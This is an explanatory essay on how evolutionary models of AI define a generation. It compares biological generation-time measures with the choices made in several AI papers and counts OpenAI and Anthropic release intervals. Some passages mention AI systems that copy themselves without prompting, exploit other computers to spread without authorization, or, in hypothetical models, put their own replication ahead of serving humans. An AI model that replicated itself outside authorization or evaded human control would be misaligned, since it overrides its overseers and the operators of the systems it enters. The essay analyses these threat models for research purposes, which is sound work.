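# Model Releases as Generations in Evolutionary Models of AI

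## What a generation is and what a model needs it for

An evolutionary model describes how the make-up of a population changes as its members reproduce at different rates. Most such models measure time in generations. A generation is one step from parent to offspring in a line of descent, and the generation time, written T, is the average time between successive generations, measured in units such as minutes or years. Biologists developed these models for organisms. Some economists and AI researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), because companies and users copy, modify and discard AI systems in large numbers. However, it is not obvious which event in the life of an AI system corresponds to a birth, a problem biologists seldom face to the same degree.

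Suppose an evolutionary model predicts that a trait, such as flattering users, will take over an AI population in 100 generations. If a generation is the public release of a new version, and the company releases one a year, the takeover lasts a century. If a generation is one rewrite of the notes an AI agent keeps between tasks, and the agent rewrites them every three minutes, the same model predicts a takeover in five hours.

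Biologists face a milder form of the problem. The choice of generation length hardly matters for humans: *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* uses 25 years, the median for great apes and humans, and reports that 20 or 30 years would change the inferred rates by only one or two percent. The choice is harder for malaria, because the parasites multiply in a patient's blood about every two days but take weeks to pass through a mosquito to the next patient. Hastings, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases*, simulated the spread of drug resistance and counted each passage between patients as a generation. They assumed six a year, or about 60 days each, though in earlier work they had assumed five. Counting rounds of multiplication in the blood would have made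 their generation some thirty times shorter. They counted passages because they wanted to know how many new infections each infection gives rise to.

### Three definitions of generation time

Even after a biologist has decided what counts as reproduction, there are three standard ways to compute the generation time, T. All three use two other quantities. The net reproductive rate, R0, is the average number of offspring an individual leaves over its lifetime. The growth rate, r, is the exponential rate at which a population grows per unit of calendar time, so N individuals become N·e^(rt) after time t. *Age × stage‐classified demographic analysis* (Caswell, de Vries and colleagues, 2018) gives the three definitions side by side.

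The growth-rate generation time is the time a population needs to grow by a factor of R0, which gives T = ln R0 / r. Dividing bacteria are the simplest case. *The Selective Advantage of the lac Operon for Escherichia coli* uses an estimate that *E. coli* in the gut of streptomycin-treated mice divides about every 80 minutes, or 18 generations a day. Each cell leaves two daughters, so R0 is 2. The population grows at r = 0.52 per hour, so T = ln 2 / 0.52 = 1.33 hours, which matches the 80-minute division time.

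This definition is convenient when growth is all that anyone can observe, but it fails for a population of constant size, where R0 is 1, r is 0, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Doubling times can also mislead. *Emergent multicellular life cycles in filamentous bacteria* explains that two populations can follow the same growth curve, and so have the same doubling time, but have different generation times because one has many births and many deaths and the other has few of each.

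The stable-age generation time is the average age gap between parents and the offspring born in a given year, in a population that grows at a steady rate. For example, if every woman has one daughter at 20 and another at 30, and all of them survive, the population grows by about 2.8 percent a year. Because of that growth, there are more 20-year-olds than 30-year-olds, so 57 of every 100 births are to 20-year-olds and the generation time is 24.3 years.

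The cohort generation time is the mean age at which the members of one cohort have their offspring. To calculate it, one follows a group of women from birth, regardless of the rest of the population, and here it is 25 years. Caswell and colleagues consider the cohort generation time the best measure of the time scale of a life history, because it is a property of an individual over its lifetime and does not change with the population's age structure.

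The definitions agree for bacteria that all divide at the same age and nearly agree for humans. They differ more when a parent reproduces both very early and very late in a fast-growing population. The last column of the table shows an invented example.

| Definition | Bacteria that divide every 80 minutes | Women with one daughter at 20 and one at 30 | A parent with one offspring at 1 month and one at 9 months |
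|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-rate: ln R0 / r | 80 minutes | 24.6 years | 3.6 months |
| Stable-age: mean gap in a growing population | 80 minutes | 24.3 years | 2.4 months |
| Cohort: mean age of a cohort's parents | 80 minutes | 25 years | 5 months |

So the definitions can differ by a factor of two even before any disagreement about AI. Within the same population, generation time also varies slightly with the inherited material one follows. In present-day hunter-gatherer societies, fathers are on average about 32 years older than their children and mothers about 26. *X-Linked MTMR8 Diversity and Evolutionary History of Sub-Saharan Populations* puts the interval for the X chromosome at about 28 years, which fits because an X chromosome passes through women two times out of three.

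Bienvenu, Demetrius and Legendre (2013), in *A General Formula for the Generation Time*, extended the stable-age idea to any life cycle that can be drawn as a diagram of states joined by arrows, subject to a mild mathematical condition on the diagram. The researcher marks the arrows that count as reproduction and traces a line of descent backward through the diagram. T is the average time between consecutive crossings of marked arrows. It equals 1 / Σe, where each e is the elasticity of a marked arrow, meaning the proportional change in the population's growth relative to a proportional change in that arrow's weight. They showed that an arrow's elasticity equals the share of steps on which the line of descent crosses it, so the inverse of the sum is the average number of steps between crossings.

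Bienvenu and colleagues' worked example is the teasel, a flowering plant whose diagram has four reproductive arrows. The elasticities of those arrows add up to 0.344 per yearly step, so T is 2.91 years. If a researcher did not count the arrow with the largest elasticity as reproduction, the sum would fall to 0.115 and T would rise to 8.7 years, even though the plants and their growth were the same. Bienvenu and colleagues leave this decision to the researcher. Many plants can multiply by splitting, and they write that whether a split counts as reproduction depends on the biological question. A similar diagram of an AI lineage would have arrows for new versions, further training and copying, and its T would also depend on which arrows the researcher counted as reproduction.

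### What the count is for

A model uses generations, first of all, to count rounds of selection. Suppose two types differ in one inherited trait, and one leaves 9.6 percent more offspring than the other in every generation. The ratio of their numbers then grows by a factor of 1.096 per generation. For the favored type to go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent, that ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase. Multiplying by 1.096 about 100 times gives that increase, so the takeover takes about 100 generations.

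The difference in log growth between the two types, here about 0.092 (the logarithm of 1.096), is the selection advantage. It needs a unit, because 0.092 per generation and 0.092 per year are different advantages unless a generation lasts a year. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, showed that the advantage per generation is the advantage per unit of time multiplied by T. Of nine articles he examined that measured fitness in continuous time, six gave neither figure and did not supply the numbers needed to work it out.

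Generations also connect R0 to r. R0 is the number of offspring and does not measure how soon they arrive. If all generations have the same length T, then R0 = e^(rT), so r = ln R0 / T. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* applies this relation to epidemics. Two lineages (lines of descent whose members share inherited traits) may both have an R0 of 2, but if T is a year for one and a week for the other, the first doubles every year and the second every week. Anyone who shortens T by redefining the generation must therefore recount the offspring, because changing the unit does not change how fast a lineage grows.

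Offspring are also harder to count when parents produce more than one kind. Caswell and colleagues point out that in the textbook case, R0 is the average lifetime number of offspring, the factor by which the population grows per generation, and the test of whether it grows at all. With several kinds of offspring, R0 is still the growth factor and the test, but it is no longer the average lifetime number of offspring. In their example of an imaginary sea animal, members born large leave 5.7 offspring each and members born small leave 0.35. The population's R0 is 1.17, which matches neither group. AI models also leave several kinds of descendant, so an R0 for AI will often be only a growth factor per generation.

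A model may also use generations to time chance events. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the MIT finance researchers Lo and Zhao (2026) assume that a failure hits a whole AI lineage with a given probability in each generation. They define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, and note that one of their results depends on this definition.

### Lewontin's conditions and four questions

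Not every repeated event can serve as a generation. The moon orbits the earth every month, for example, but nothing evolves as a result. The usual statement of what natural selection requires comes from three principles the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, which *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* quotes. Individuals differ in form or behavior (variation). Those differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential reproduction). Offspring resemble their parents in these traits, so a parent's success affects the traits of later generations (inheritance).

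The conditions are abstract enough to look portable, but they contain biological terms that someone has to fill in first. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* names three that need a formal definition before the recipe can leave biology: heritable differences, fitness-related traits, and individuals. For AI the filling-in takes the form of a proposal that such-and-such an event is a birth. Call an event put forward in this way a candidate generation. Whatever the event produces, be it a new version, a new set of notes or a new running copy, Lewontin's conditions lead to four questions about it:

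1. Does it descend from an identifiable parent?
2. Can it inherit traits that differ from the parent's?
3. Does its number of descendants depend on those traits?
4. Does it become a parent in turn?

The question about the parent comes from inheritance, because checking whether offspring resemble their parents requires knowing whose offspring they are. Parentage is sometimes unclear in biology too. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* lists some doubtful cases: a plant that spreads and later breaks into separate pieces, a community of species that keeps re-forming, and a branch of the evolutionary tree that splits in two.

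The question about differing traits covers both variation and inheritance. The offspring must be able to differ from its parent, and the difference must be in whatever the offspring passes on. When a photographer makes a thousand prints from one negative, a scratch on one print doesn't appear on the next, because each print is made from the negative. A scratch on the negative would appear on every print made afterward.

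Differential reproduction means that the number of descendants depends on the trait itself. If a company copies one model widely because it is cheap to run, any quirk of its manner spreads too, even though the quirk did not contribute to the copying. A trait that does increase reproduction can still disappear by chance. According to Hastings and colleagues, chance eliminates a new malaria mutation with a 5 percent advantage per generation between 90 and 99 percent of the time, because it begins as a single copy and most single copies leave no descendants. The effect of selection appears over many copies and many rounds.

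Lewontin's wording only hints at the last question, whether offspring become parents themselves, by referring to future generations in the plural, but a model that runs for 100 generations has to answer it. A mule has two known parents and resembles both, but it has no foals. Selection can act on each mule, but its effects don't carry over, because the next mules again come from horses and donkeys. An event whose products never become parents can sort a population but cannot produce the cumulative change that the formulas above assume.

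A candidate generation in AI may also meet one requirement fully and another only partly. Human body cells are a similar case. They vary, pass their features to daughter cells and multiply at different rates, so they undergo selection by Lewontin's conditions, which sometimes results in cancer. But most of their lineages end when the body dies. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith handles such cases by treating populations as more or less typical Darwinian populations, and *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* reports the view that body cells meet the minimum conditions without being good examples.

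*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that selection requires only variation related to fitness and what it calls memory, meaning that the distribution of variants in a population stays stable enough for selection to work on it. On this view, things that persist without reproducing can still evolve by natural selection. If that is right, a system that fails the questions about parents could still be under selection, which matters to anyone worried about selection among AI systems. But a generation is a step from parent to offspring, so a system without parents has no generations to count. A model of selection in such a system would have to measure time in other units, such as days or hours.

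### The AI events that could count

The candidates for a generation in AI differ in what passes from parent to offspring, but for most of them it is the weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how a modern AI model behaves. A training run sets the weights by showing the model a large amount of data and adjusting them little by little until its outputs improve. A developer may start a run from random numbers or from the weights of an existing model, and the difference matters a good deal to the question of a model's parents.

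A release is the public or commercial launch of a new model version. It is a company's decision and follows much work that outsiders do not see, often including several training runs. Successive releases under one brand name make up a model family, the usual example of an AI lineage.

A fine-tuning run trains an existing model further and yields a changed set of weights, with the original model as the obvious parent. It is normally much smaller than the run that produced the original. Besides the developer, customers and hobbyists can also fine-tune a model if they have access to the weights or to a service that trains on their behalf.

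Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, so it need not share any of the teacher's weights. In biological terms, it inherits by imitation, and it may acquire much of the teacher's behavior.

An instance is one running copy of a model. Thousands of instances can run at once from the same weights, and each lasts until its operator shuts it down, which may be after one conversation. Lo and Zhao use the word slightly differently, to mean a fixed amount of computing power that is enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a large system in their model counts as several instances.

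An AI agent is a model that works on multi-step tasks. Agent memory is text or data, stored outside the weights, that the agent reads and rewrites between tasks. It may hold notes on a user's preferences, a record of past mistakes, or instructions the agent has written for later use. The memory changes without training, so the agent's behavior can drift while the weights stay the same. An operator can also copy the memory from one agent to another.

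## How published models of AI evolution set the generation

Researchers who write about AI evolution have chosen different events from this list to mark a generation. The generation lengths they use range from about two and a half seconds to a year, a more than ten-million-fold difference. Some don't specify a length because it doesn't affect the answer to their question.

### Generations as short as the hardware allows

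Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the case for very short generations in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He contrasts a human, who takes decades to grow up, with an AI that could copy its own code, change any part of it and run the result, and suggests that such changes might come hundreds or thousands of times an hour. He argues that evolution depends on "not absolute time, but the number of generations that pass", and imagines several AI generations fitting into minutes and millions or billions into a human lifetime.

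He does not convert these figures into a generation time, but doing so is simple if we assume a lifetime of 80 years, or about 42 million minutes.

| Hendrycks's figure | Time per generation | Generations in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| A million in a lifetime | 42 minutes | 1 million |
| A hundred changes an hour | 36 seconds | 70 million |
| A thousand changes an hour | 3.6 seconds | 700 million |
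| A billion in a lifetime | 2.5 seconds | 1 billion |

The figures mostly agree, except for the lowest, because several generations in a few minutes would add up to at least ten million in a lifetime. But Hendrycks gives them all in a story he labels fictional, speculative and far from certain, about a future in which AIs run the development of new AIs. He does not tie them to any existing system, so they are not estimates of how fast AI evolves now.

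His general claim, that generations matter and absolute time does not, doesn't depend on the story. The claim holds if the selection advantage per generation stays the same as generations get shorter. The 100-generation takeover from the earlier example would then take just under three days at 42 minutes a generation, and about four minutes at 2.5 seconds.

However, a variant spreads only when something about it leads to more copies, and that can take time. Suppose customers prefer a variant, and their choices give it a selection advantage of 0.092 per year. If the AI rewrites its code every 2.5 seconds, the advantage per generation is about seven billionths, by Chevin's relation. The takeover still takes about a century, because its length depends on the advantage per year and not on the number of generations. Hendrycks's claim therefore requires variants to be judged faster as well as edited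 faster. That is plausible in his story, because humans have by then handed most decisions to AIs.

### One cycle of training and deployment

Lo and Zhao model a few hundred generations at most, while Hendrycks imagines as many as a billion in a lifetime. Lo and Zhao ask whether natural selection will favor AI systems that help humans, in a model where humans can in turn help AI systems reproduce. Each instance is either aligned, spending a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans such as public health work, or self-directed, spending everything on its own replication. A lineage's inherited trait is the share of its instances that take the aligned action.

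Each AI generation is either normal or hit by a shock, which is a failure across the whole lineage, such as a fault in shared weights or a break in hardware supply. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves m offspring and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c), where c is the fraction of offspring it loses by helping humans. After a shock, humans restore some instances and prefer the aligned ones.

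In one illustration, Lo and Zhao set m at 2, c at 0.10 and the chance of a shock at 5 percent per generation. They also assume that humans recognize aligned instances without error and that the AI cannot recover alone. An aligned instance then leaves 1.8 offspring in a normal generation and 1 in a shock, while a self-directed instance leaves 2 and 0. A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first shock destroys it. Selection favors a half-aligned lineage over both a wholly self-directed and a fully aligned one. The half-aligned lineage grows by a factor of 1.9 in normal generations and halves in shocks, so its log growth averages 0.575 per generation, against 0.558 for the fully aligned lineage.

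Humans also reproduce in this model, but much more slowly, so Lo and Zhao define M as the number of AI generations per human generation. They take an AI generation to be one training-deployment cycle, lasting three months to a year, and a human generation to be 25 to 30 years. M therefore ranges from 25 (one-year cycles over 25 years) to 120 (three-month cycles over 30 years). Over 80 years, these cycle lengths give 80 to 320 AI generations. Hendrycks's lowest figure, a million, is about 3,000 times the top of this range.

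Most of the uncertainty in M comes from the length of an AI cycle, which changes M by a factor of four. The length of a human generation is well established and changes M by only a fifth. Lo and Zhao offer the limits of three months and one year as an approximation for today and don't derive them from a list of dated models. For some worked figures they use M = 50, which corresponds to a cycle of six or seven months.

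A long generation suits the rest of their model because they draw the state of the environment once per generation and assume that each draw is independent of the last. A fault in shared weights lasts until someone repairs or replaces them, and a hardware shortage may last for months. If a generation lasted minutes, one shortage would continue through thousands of them, and the draws would no longer be independent. Using Hendrycks's intervals in this model would therefore require changing its treatment of shocks as well as the value of M.

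The probabilities in the model also depend on the unit chosen as an AI generation. Suppose a single shock ends an AI lineage because it cannot restore itself and humans have lost the ability to restore it. If the chance of a shock is 2 percent per AI generation, the chance of at least one during a human generation of M AI generations is 1 − 0.98^M, which is 40 percent at M = 25 and 91 percent at M = 120. Most of this difference comes from applying the same 2 percent to cycles of different lengths. Two percent per one-year cycle means one shock in 50 years on average, while 2 percent per three-month cycle means one in 12.5 years. Keeping shocks at one in 50 years lowers the chance per three-month cycle to 0.5 percent, and the chance over 120 cycles is then 45 percent. This is still higher than 40 percent because 120 three-month cycles last 30 years and 25 one-year cycles last 25.

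The same care applies to the result that Lo and Zhao flag as dependent on the definition of a generation. If humans restore instances after shocks but give no other reward, the aligned share that selection favors cannot exceed p/c, where p is the chance of a shock and c the cost of alignment, both per cycle. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.10, the limit is 20 percent. If the cycles are redefined to be a quarter as long and only p is adjusted, the limit falls to 5 percent. Spreading the cost over the four shorter cycles as well lowers c to about 0.026 and brings the limit back to 19 percent. The limit changes substantially only if the frequency of shocks changes relative to the cost of alignment over the same period.

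### An individual and a generation from different levels

Lo and Zhao build on a 2011 model by Brennan and Lo, in which individuals live for one generation, reproduce and die. To apply it to AI, they match each term in the model to something in biology and something in AI:

| Term | In biology | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | An organism | An instance, defined as a fixed amount of computing power |
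| Generation | A lifespan | A training-deployment cycle, months to a year |
| Offspring | Number of descendants | Instances carried into the next cycle |
| Type | Heritable behavior | A policy, which training passes on as faithfully as its designers arrange |
| Systematic risk | A shared environment | A failure of weights, data, hardware or infrastructure that a lineage has in common |
| Environment | A habitat | Markets, energy and hardware supply, law, and the human population |

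The generation in the biology column is the lifespan of the individual, but this doesn't hold in the AI column, at least if "instance" has its ordinary meaning, because an operator may shut down a running copy long before the next training cycle.

Their definition of an instance as a fixed amount of computing power removes part of the difficulty, because that much computing power can serve thousands of conversations over a whole cycle. An instance's offspring are the instances that the lineage can run in the next cycle using the revenue and attention it earned, much as a shop opens new branches with its profits.

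Parentage remains a difficulty. New instances get their policy from a training run, and the run doesn't start from any single instance, because the whole lineage has the same weights. If one instance earned twice as much as its neighbors, the extra offspring would inherit nothing specific to it. By the first of the four questions, an instance has a parent lineage but no parent instance. The arithmetic still works, since Lo and Zhao track only the total size of each lineage, but the heritable differences are between lineages. In a market with four model families and a million instances, selection acts among four competitors.

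The definition of the individual also affects the main result. A mixed lineage can outgrow both pure ones only if its instances choose their actions independently, so that some are aligned whenever a shock comes. Lo and Zhao note that if all the instances of a lineage acted as one, its growth rate would be a weighted average of the two pure rates, so a mixture could never outgrow the better of them. In the illustration above, the fully aligned lineage would then grow fastest, and the half-aligned one would disappear at the first shock that came in a self-directed generation. They consider independence most natural for separately deployed copies, and only an approximation when several instances make up one large copy that acts as a unit. They cover the extreme case in an appendix.

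### Counting steps without a calendar

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a draft dated two days after that one, Lo and Zhao again start from Brennan and Lo's model, but they ask how quickly a population adjusts after its environment changes. They compare selection alone, selection plus learning that offspring inherit, and agents that also generate and test variants of themselves. A generation is one "improvement cycle" of a model or agent. They measure adaptation time in generations and do not convert it to calendar time.

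Improvement cycles can be far shorter than training cycles. Lo and Zhao's opening example is OpenAI's account of roughly 10,000 agents that shared intermediate findings and reached a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics in about 88 hours. Any cycle of improvement within that search lasted less than four days, whereas the shortest generation in their other paper is three months. The two papers are compatible because only the coevolution model has to align AI generations with human ones.

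A model can safely leave out calendar time as long as an improvement cycle takes equally long under each mechanism. An agent that tests twenty variants of itself before passing on the best may need more time per cycle than one that simply learns, unless it can test them in parallel. Lo and Zhao partly allow for this by including a penalty for each variant when calculating how much an agent should search. But they rank the mechanisms by adaptation time in generations, so a ranking in days would also require the length of a cycle for each mechanism.

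In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, goes further and makes the generation purely a count of design steps. He models AI programs as points on a branching tree, where each program designs the successors one step below it. Humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this allocation is the program's fitness. Every program except the first has exactly one designer, so parentage is never in doubt.

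Harris writes that in practice each AI would have a fixed amount of time to produce its successor, and a run might crash or fail to finish. He does not specify the time limit. His theorems concern what happens after very many steps, and the long-run result is the same whether a step takes an hour or a year.

With this simplification, a program benefits from working quickly only if it would otherwise miss the deadline, since programs that often miss it have lower fitness. If two lineages both double their computing power with every successor, but one needs a day per successor and the other two days, the first doubles twice as often in calendar time. In Harris's model, both double once per step. To study whether hasty designers would displace careful ones, a modeler would need to give each lineage its own T.

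In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the biologist Giorgio Gilestro (2026) counts each round of retraining as a generation. In a generation with one parent and one child, the researcher draws n samples of the parent's output, may add m samples of verified real data, and fits the child to the pooled samples. Without the real data, this matches the Wright-Fisher process, the standard model in population genetics of how variants spread or vanish by chance.

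Chance acts only when a child model learns from a finite sample, so it is natural to measure time in training rounds. In Gilestro's formula, the expected diversity of what the models know shrinks by a fraction 1/n per round, where n is the number of samples. With 200 samples per round and no real data, half of that diversity is lost after about 138 rounds. That would take four and a half months for a laboratory that retrained daily and 138 years for one that retrained yearly, so a forecast based on the formula must also specify the time between rounds.

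His model also takes its individuals and its generation from different levels. The generation is a retrained model, while the "population" is the sample that the child trains on and the individuals are the examples in it. This is tidier than Lo and Zhao's arrangement in one respect, because each example lasts exactly one generation. However, the model describes what a learner retains, not competition among many AI models, and n is not the number of models.

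### Claims of speed that name no generation

Some authors argue that AI will evolve quickly but do not say what a generation is. Three of them, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, wrote the paper that began a recent exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. This definition is compatible with several generation times at once, because these can change at very different rates. For example, a developer might swap a component in an afternoon and revise the deployment conditions once a year.

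*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarizes two reasons for expecting AI to evolve fast. AI systems will be able to inherit acquired traits, and they will be able to improve by design instead of waiting for a useful random mutation. Both reasons concern how much can change in a generation, and neither makes the generation shorter.

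The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that they had overstated how close the danger is. An evolutionary model can estimate how close a danger is in calendar time only if it has both a number of generations and a generation time. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, give neither. They write that any speculation about the timescale calls for "restrained confidence", because AI developers disclose so little and AI progress can feed on itself. They also note that their intuition converges with Hendrycks's. However, they agree with him on the need for immediate regulation, and his intervals come from a hypothetical story, so the agreement is not evidence for a particular generation time.

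Müller and colleagues base their concern on cases in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to copy themselves without authorization. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution. If each copy counted as a birth, a generation would be closer to the lifetime of an instance than to a release.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the warning but argue that regulators cannot act on it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Generation time would be a sensible quantity to include, because a regulator who reviews a lineage once a year would miss almost every generation if each lasted an hour.

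The Open Forum commentary *The evolution of AI* treats each new AI model as a fresh supply of variation. That makes a new model a variant rather than a generation. If ten companies each launch one model a year, a new variant appears about every five weeks, but each company's lineage advances by only one generation a year. Counting every launch in the industry as a generation would make evolution seem to speed up whenever another company entered the market.

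### The choices side by side

| Author | Event | Interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | An AI copies and edits its own code | 2.5 seconds to 42 minutes, from his figures | Software can change as fast as hardware allows |
| Lo and Zhao, coevolution | One training-deployment cycle | Three months to a year | The model must match AI generations to human ones |
| Lo and Zhao, adaptation | One improvement cycle of a model or agent | None | They compare mechanisms generation by generation |
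| Harris | One step of self-design | A fixed time limit of unstated length | Long-run results do not depend on the length of a step |
| Gilestro | One round of retraining on a parent's output | None | Loss by chance depends on rounds and sample size |
| Müller and colleagues, reply to Boudry | Self-copying, which they do not define as a generation | None | They urge restraint about timescales |

The only measured generation time in the table is the human one that Lo and Zhao use to calculate M. Their AI figure of three months to a year is an approximation, and Hendrycks's seconds and minutes are hypothetical. Gilestro ran his generations on real networks, so he observed the event that marks each one, but he recorded rounds rather than days. Lo and Zhao's interval is the easiest of the AI intervals to check from outside, because a cycle of training and deployment normally includes a release,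 and companies announce release dates.

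## Counting model releases as generations

A common rule of thumb puts six to eighteen months between generations of AI models. OpenAI's models are convenient for testing this because they are numbered in order. The dates below come from endoflife.date, which tracks when software products launch and lose support. Where OpenAI gives a date for one of these models, in an announcement or in the model's full name, the two sources agree to within a day. The site is less reliable on side products. For example, it lists the release of GPT-5 pro two months earlier than the date in OpenAI's own name for that model.

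| OpenAI release | Date | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 6, 2023 | 237 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 189 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | 336 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 115 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 |
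| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29, 2026 | 26 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 17, 2026 | 49 |

If only whole-number releases count as generations, there are two intervals. GPT-5 came 877 days (29 months) after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra came 392 days (13 months) after GPT-5. The rule of thumb fits one of these intervals but is far off for the other.

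If every row counts, the four steps from GPT-4 to GPT-5 average 219 days, about seven months, which is near the rule's minimum. The nine steps since GPT-5 average 52 days, and the longest, 97 days, is about half that minimum. The pace has changed little over those nine steps. The five from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra average 53 days, and adding the two releases since then lowers the average to 49.

The average time between releases depends on which models the table includes. OpenAI also sold a separate series of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Adding o1 (December 2024) and o3 (April 2025) would cut the average step between GPT-4 and GPT-5 from 219 days to 146. Leaving out GPT-5.3 Codex, a specialized coding model, would raise the 53-day average to 67. The broadest count includes every model on the endoflife.date list, even image and speech models, and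 gives 37 models between February 5 and November 19, 2026, or one every eight days.

### A second developer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells them in tiers that differ in size and price. Haiku is the cheapest, followed by Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives each current model an earliest retirement date, and this turns out to be a good guide to launch dates. Opus 5.5, for example, launched on September 22, 2026, according to endoflife.date, and its earliest retirement date is exactly a year later. Applying the same one-year offset to the other models gives these intervals:

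| Claude tier | Period | Steps | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 4.5 (November 24, 2025) to 5.5 (September 22, 2026) | 5 | 60 days |
| Fable | 5 (June 9, 2026) to 5.2 (November 9, 2026) | 2 | 77 days |
| Sonnet | 4.5 (September 29, 2025) to 5.5 (September 28, 2026) | 3 | 121 days |
| Haiku | 4.5 (October 15, 2025) to 5.5 (October 7, 2026) | 1 | 357 days |

Two of the table's starting dates come from other sources. The launch date of Opus 4.5 is from Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site. The date for Sonnet 4.5 is the one in the model's full name, which can be earlier than the launch date. For example, the date in Opus 4.5's full name is November 1, about three weeks before its launch.

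Over roughly the same year, the Opus line advanced six times as fast as the Haiku line, so a single generation time for "Claude" would describe neither. Tech Jacks Solutions counts seven Anthropic models in the six and a half months from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. As one sequence, they come an average of 33 days apart, but that average mixes tiers, and a Sonnet release doesn't advance the Opus line.

Anthropic's whole-number releases fit the rule of thumb better than OpenAI's. ScriptByAI, another technology site, dates Claude 1 to March 14, 2023, Claude 2 to July 11, 2023 and Claude 3 to March 4, 2024. The names of the first Claude 4 models include the date May 14, 2025, and Fable 5 opened the Claude 5 series on June 9, 2026. The intervals are four, eight, fourteen and thirteen months. Four of the six whole-number intervals across both companies fall between six and eighteen months. The rule of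 thumb therefore describes how often companies change the whole number, but since 2025 it has not described how often they release a model.

Lo and Zhao assume that a training-deployment cycle takes three months to a year, but eight of OpenAI's last nine release intervals are shorter than three months. Their range could still be right, because a company can work on several models at once. If each model takes nine months to build and the company starts a new one every two months, it will release a model every two months even though each cycle lasts nine. The release interval equals the generation time, which is the age of a parent model when its offspring is released, only if each release is the parent of the next.

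### What a version number marks

Whether one release is the parent of the next depends on what the developer did between them. If it pretrained a new model, it repeated the first and largest stage of training from random weights, so the new model has no parent in terms of weights. If it trained the earlier release's weights further, the earlier release is clearly the parent. If it changed only the name, price or safeguards, there is no offspring because the weights are the same.

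Developers seldom publish which of these happened. In the clearest disclosure, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are two names for the same underlying model. Fable carries safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's table listed 16 active models in early December 2026, but three were Mythos versions of a Fable model, which leaves 13.

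A model can also change without getting a new name. OpenAI lists two dated versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, under one name, so a researcher who counted version numbers would miss the change between them.

A model's training cut-off, the date after which it saw no new data, is a weaker clue. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a cut-off of August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The cut-off changed with the small version step from 4.6 to 4.7 but not with the larger one from 4.8 to 5. If a new cut-off meant a new pretraining run, Opus 4.7 would begin a new generation and Fable 5 would continue it.

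But a model's training cut-off doesn't prove whether it was pretrained from scratch or built on an earlier model. A developer can give an old model a later cut-off by training it further on recent text. Two models of different sizes can also have the same cut-off because they were pretrained separately on the same data. Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.8, which would be surprising if the two were closely related, but the price difference doesn't prove that they aren't.

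Researchers also use the word "generation" loosely. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tests Google's Gemini models with puzzles modeled on human intelligence tests and describes the series as six generations: 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro. Flash and Pro are two sizes that Google sells side by side, so the series is closer to three generations of two product lines.

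The apparent rate of progress depends on how generations are counted. Compared with 1.5 Flash, the odds of a correct answer were about 32 times higher for 3.0 Flash and more than 50 times higher for 3.1 Pro. A 50-fold gain over five steps averages a factor of 2.2 per generation, while a 32-fold gain over two steps within the Flash line averages a factor of 5.7. The smaller figure does not measure improvement from parent to offspring alone, because it also averages in two steps from one model size to another, which multiplied the odds by less than two.

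### What passes from one release to the next

Even a model pretrained from random weights inherits something from earlier models. Its developer can reuse their training data, with additions and corrections, and their training recipe, meaning the order, settings and goals of the training stages. The developer can also distill an old model into the new one, and its staff remember what failed last time. Lo and Zhao allow for some of this when they define a lineage as instances that share a heritable policy, "such as those of a model family or training recipe".

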